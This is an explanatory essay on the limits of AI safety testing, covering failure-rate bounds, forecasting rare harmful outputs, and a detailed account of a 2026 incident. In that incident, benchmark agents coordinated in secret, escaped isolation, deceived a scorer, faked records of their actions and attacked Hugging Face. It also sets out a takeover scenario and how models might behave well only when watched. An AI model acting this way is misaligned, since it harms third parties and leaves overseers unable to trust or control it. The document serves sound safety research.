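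Good test results won't settle the disagreement. If training removes bad behavior and similar behavior doesn't return, the model may have become safer, as an optimist will conclude, or it may have learned to recognize tests. The *Appendices* describe an experiment that would change Cotra's mind. A researcher would find an ability that a model already has, design RL that rewards using it, and predict that the model will learn some other particular thing instead. If researchers repeatedly made such predictions correctly in different areas, they would show that they understand what training produces well enough to expect something other than pure reward-seeking. Cotra expects most people, including optimists, to think such results would be very hard to get.

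### What clean tests can rule out

Even when a model isn't hiding anything, testing can miss rare behavior. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each use, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

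After $n$ tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$.

Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests and people then use it 100 million times. The tests show that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which still allows as many as 30,000 failures. To lower that bound to one in 100 million, the developer would need the model to pass 300 million tests without a failure. If the true rate were one in a million, the model would have a 99% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and it would then fail about 100 times in use.

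The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble later use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question provide far less evidence than ten thousand different questions. No matter how many questions about road trips testers asked the model trained on poisonous fish recipes, they would have missed how it behaved when the subject was fishing.

Small changes to a model's surroundings can greatly change its behavior. OpenAI measured how often models compromised computer infrastructure during one cybersecurity test, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. In this case the models were more dangerous in the test than in ordinary use, but the opposite could just as easily happen.

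### Forecasting a behavior before it appears

A developer can learn more from a test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A query that gets a refusal on one attempt might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability and use it to predict failures that haven't yet occurred.

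Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ reaches, so that it roughly describes the worst query in a set of $n$. To estimate $Q(n)$ for sets too large to test, Jones and colleagues turned to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed the one called the Gumbel distribution, applied to the score $-\log(-\log p)$ of each query, where $p$ is its elicitation probability. This gives

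$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimated the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest scores in the test set.

An invented example shows what the formula does. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$, and the worst of 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, and by the formula it halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of queries:

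| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably see nothing wrong, but could still predict from the trend that 100,000 queries are likely to include one that works a tenth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several versions of Anthropic's Claude. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results from larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors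 must have been very large, though mostly where the forecast and the true value were both tiny probabilities.

A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it gives false confidence. The extreme-value method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries and not just the worst ones. It also did fairly well with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying oneself elsewhere. But the researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it would do as an agent.

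The forecasts assumed that queries in use differ from test queries only in number, and come from the same source. But someone trying to misuse a model will adapt to its refusals, and customers find uses that no tester thought of. The forecasts also covered sets of queries at most about 1,000 times as large as the test set. Going from 10,000 tests to 100 million uses would be a 10,000-fold increase.

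A more basic limitation of the method for strategies nobody has seen is that the developer has to define the behavior in advance. Nobody can estimate how close a model came to doing something they haven't thought of. Defining the behavior by its result helps. A test for "gained access to a system without permission" would include methods nobody has invented yet, provided the developer notices when it happens.

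### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI gained access to many systems without permission, and OpenAI did not work out what they had done until about a week after the attack ended. The company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can attack software. Each agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string called the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

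*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

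Many of these agents had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI says that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. So they set out to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

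The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so an agent could have had a perfect score just by submitting the flag. A forecaster who knew the real scoring rule might have predicted that agents would cheat in that simple way and stop. To predict the attack, the forecaster would also have had to foresee the agents' false belief.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues think most cared more about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping their peers. An AI system classified the agents, and the investigators didn't have time to check its classifications carefully. On either account, the agents wanted a better score, and neither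 report suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face or free themselves from human control.

The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. A few had ethical objections that changed what they did, and one refused to take part. For most, such doubts made little difference. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then justified continuing by saying that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

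### What had happened before

How the behavior arose in training was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation, so the account of earlier events comes mainly from OpenAI. It shows that much of the July attack had precedents:

| Conduct | Before July 7 | From July 7 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating to get a score | Training rewarded some of it, and it became more common | Hundreds of agents worked together to deceive the scorer |
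| Sending messages between isolated agents | One agent left a note on May 12, and a message board soon grew up | Coordinators gave out work to other agents |
| Getting onto the internet | An attempt failed on May 8, and others succeeded by May 26 | Agents found a new way out |
| Using strangers' login details found online | Agents did this at least twice in May | Agents used them to get into a company's internal systems |
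| Taking over a shared service | Agents took control of one inside OpenAI in late June | Agents took control of some of Hugging Face's servers |
| Falsifying records of their own actions | OpenAI mentions attempts but gives no dates | About 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions, apparently small tests |
| Risking their own task to help others | Neither report describes any | Several agents ended their runs early in experiments for the group |

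Whether the attack was a novel strategy depends on what it is compared with. Many of its parts were familiar from what training had rewarded, but the combination was new. Little of it was new compared with the training text, since people have written at length about how groups of hackers divide up their work. Some of the security flaws were previously unknown to anyone, and OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorized attack.

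The warning argument was right that clumsier attempts would come first. The agent that failed to reach the internet on May 8 was trying to open linked files it needed for a spreadsheet. But the warnings did not prevent the attack. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and OpenAI's staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but saw no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity brought down the shared service they had taken over. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, although its senior incident staff had not understood what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

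The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, because OpenAI found many of the precedents by searching the reasoning in millions of past attempts after the events of July revealed what to look for. Still, some of the trends were measurable in advance. In one training run behind the research model, agents probed their surroundings for unintended tools more often as training went on. Unauthorized messages did not become more common overall, but serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, increased sharply. Agents were also more likely to use the message board when they had a harder task or more time to think. From these trends, a forecaster in early July could reasonably have expected persistent agents with impossible tasks to look for outside help together. Predicting that 700 of them would attack one particular company would have been much harder.

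The size of the attack also shows how wrong it can be to assume that agents fail independently. Of the 533 agents that used the message board during the main part of the attack, over 90% joined in. If each had decided alone, with even a one-in-ten chance of attacking, so many would almost never have joined. Each agent's decision depended on what it read from the others, so even ten thousand tests of isolated agents would be of little use for predicting what agents do when they can communicate.

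Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gives a much more alarming interpretation. She feels that this incident is more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test, to a full AI takeover. She expects agents to be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company within about six months. Such agents could recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to catch them and gradually gain control of the company's work. She isn't sure there will be another warning as clear as this one.

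The comparison with earlier hacks is hard to dispute, but "more than halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure the distance. The July agents were also far from patient. They wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, and tried to fool a scorer rather than the people who would later read their transcripts. OpenAI adds that the safeguards it uses on its public products were switched off, and that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the agents' actions. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have hidden more from people if they had tried, and the faked actions in the transcripts support her on that point. The incident is strong evidence that agents can organize large and harmful projects without instructions, but weaker evidence that they will do so for goals that last beyond a single task.

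METR wants outside researchers to examine whether such behavior can be traced to particular RL runs or appears suddenly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If it usually builds up over a training run, as OpenAI's charts suggest it did here, developers could watch for the trend. They would have much less time to respond if it appeared suddenly.

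### If models needed fewer examples

The warning argument relies partly on models learning slowly. Suppose training has to reward a harmful act 500 times before it becomes a habit, and the developer has a 1% chance of noticing each instance. The chance that nobody notices in time is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If a more efficient model needed only 20 instances, the chance would be $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. To be as safe as before, the developer would have to notice about 22% of instances instead of 1%.

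Agents that share a message board already learn specific methods this quickly. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to obtain files from Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed the method and posted it. Agents joined the attack fastest about four hours after the discovery. They only had to read a post to learn the method, with no new training. Their willingness to use what they read probably took much longer to develop, over weeks of RL that rewarded similar conduct. A developer may therefore have a reasonable chance of seeing a tendency form, but very little chance of seeing each new method before it spreads.

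Higher sample efficiency should also make bad behavior easier to correct. OpenAI needed only 120 examples of secure code to undo the broad misalignment that insecure code had caused, and a better learner might need fewer. Correction in context can work with a single example. During the attack, one agent considered emailing the owner of a private data set to ask for access, and asked the other agents for consent. Another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

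But faster correction helps only after someone has found the problem, and a model can learn a bad habit from rewards that nobody examined. The agents in July almost never considered telling a person what was happening.

A quick learner could also draw the wrong lesson from being corrected. If a developer penalizes five attempts to break into other systems, the model might learn not to break into systems, or it might learn not to do so where the developer can see. All five examples fit both lessons. A slower learner would face the same ambiguity, but the developer would have more time to notice which lesson it was learning. To distinguish the two lessons, the developer would need examples in which the model believes nobody is watching, but a model that knows a lot about how companies test AI systems may be hard to convince.
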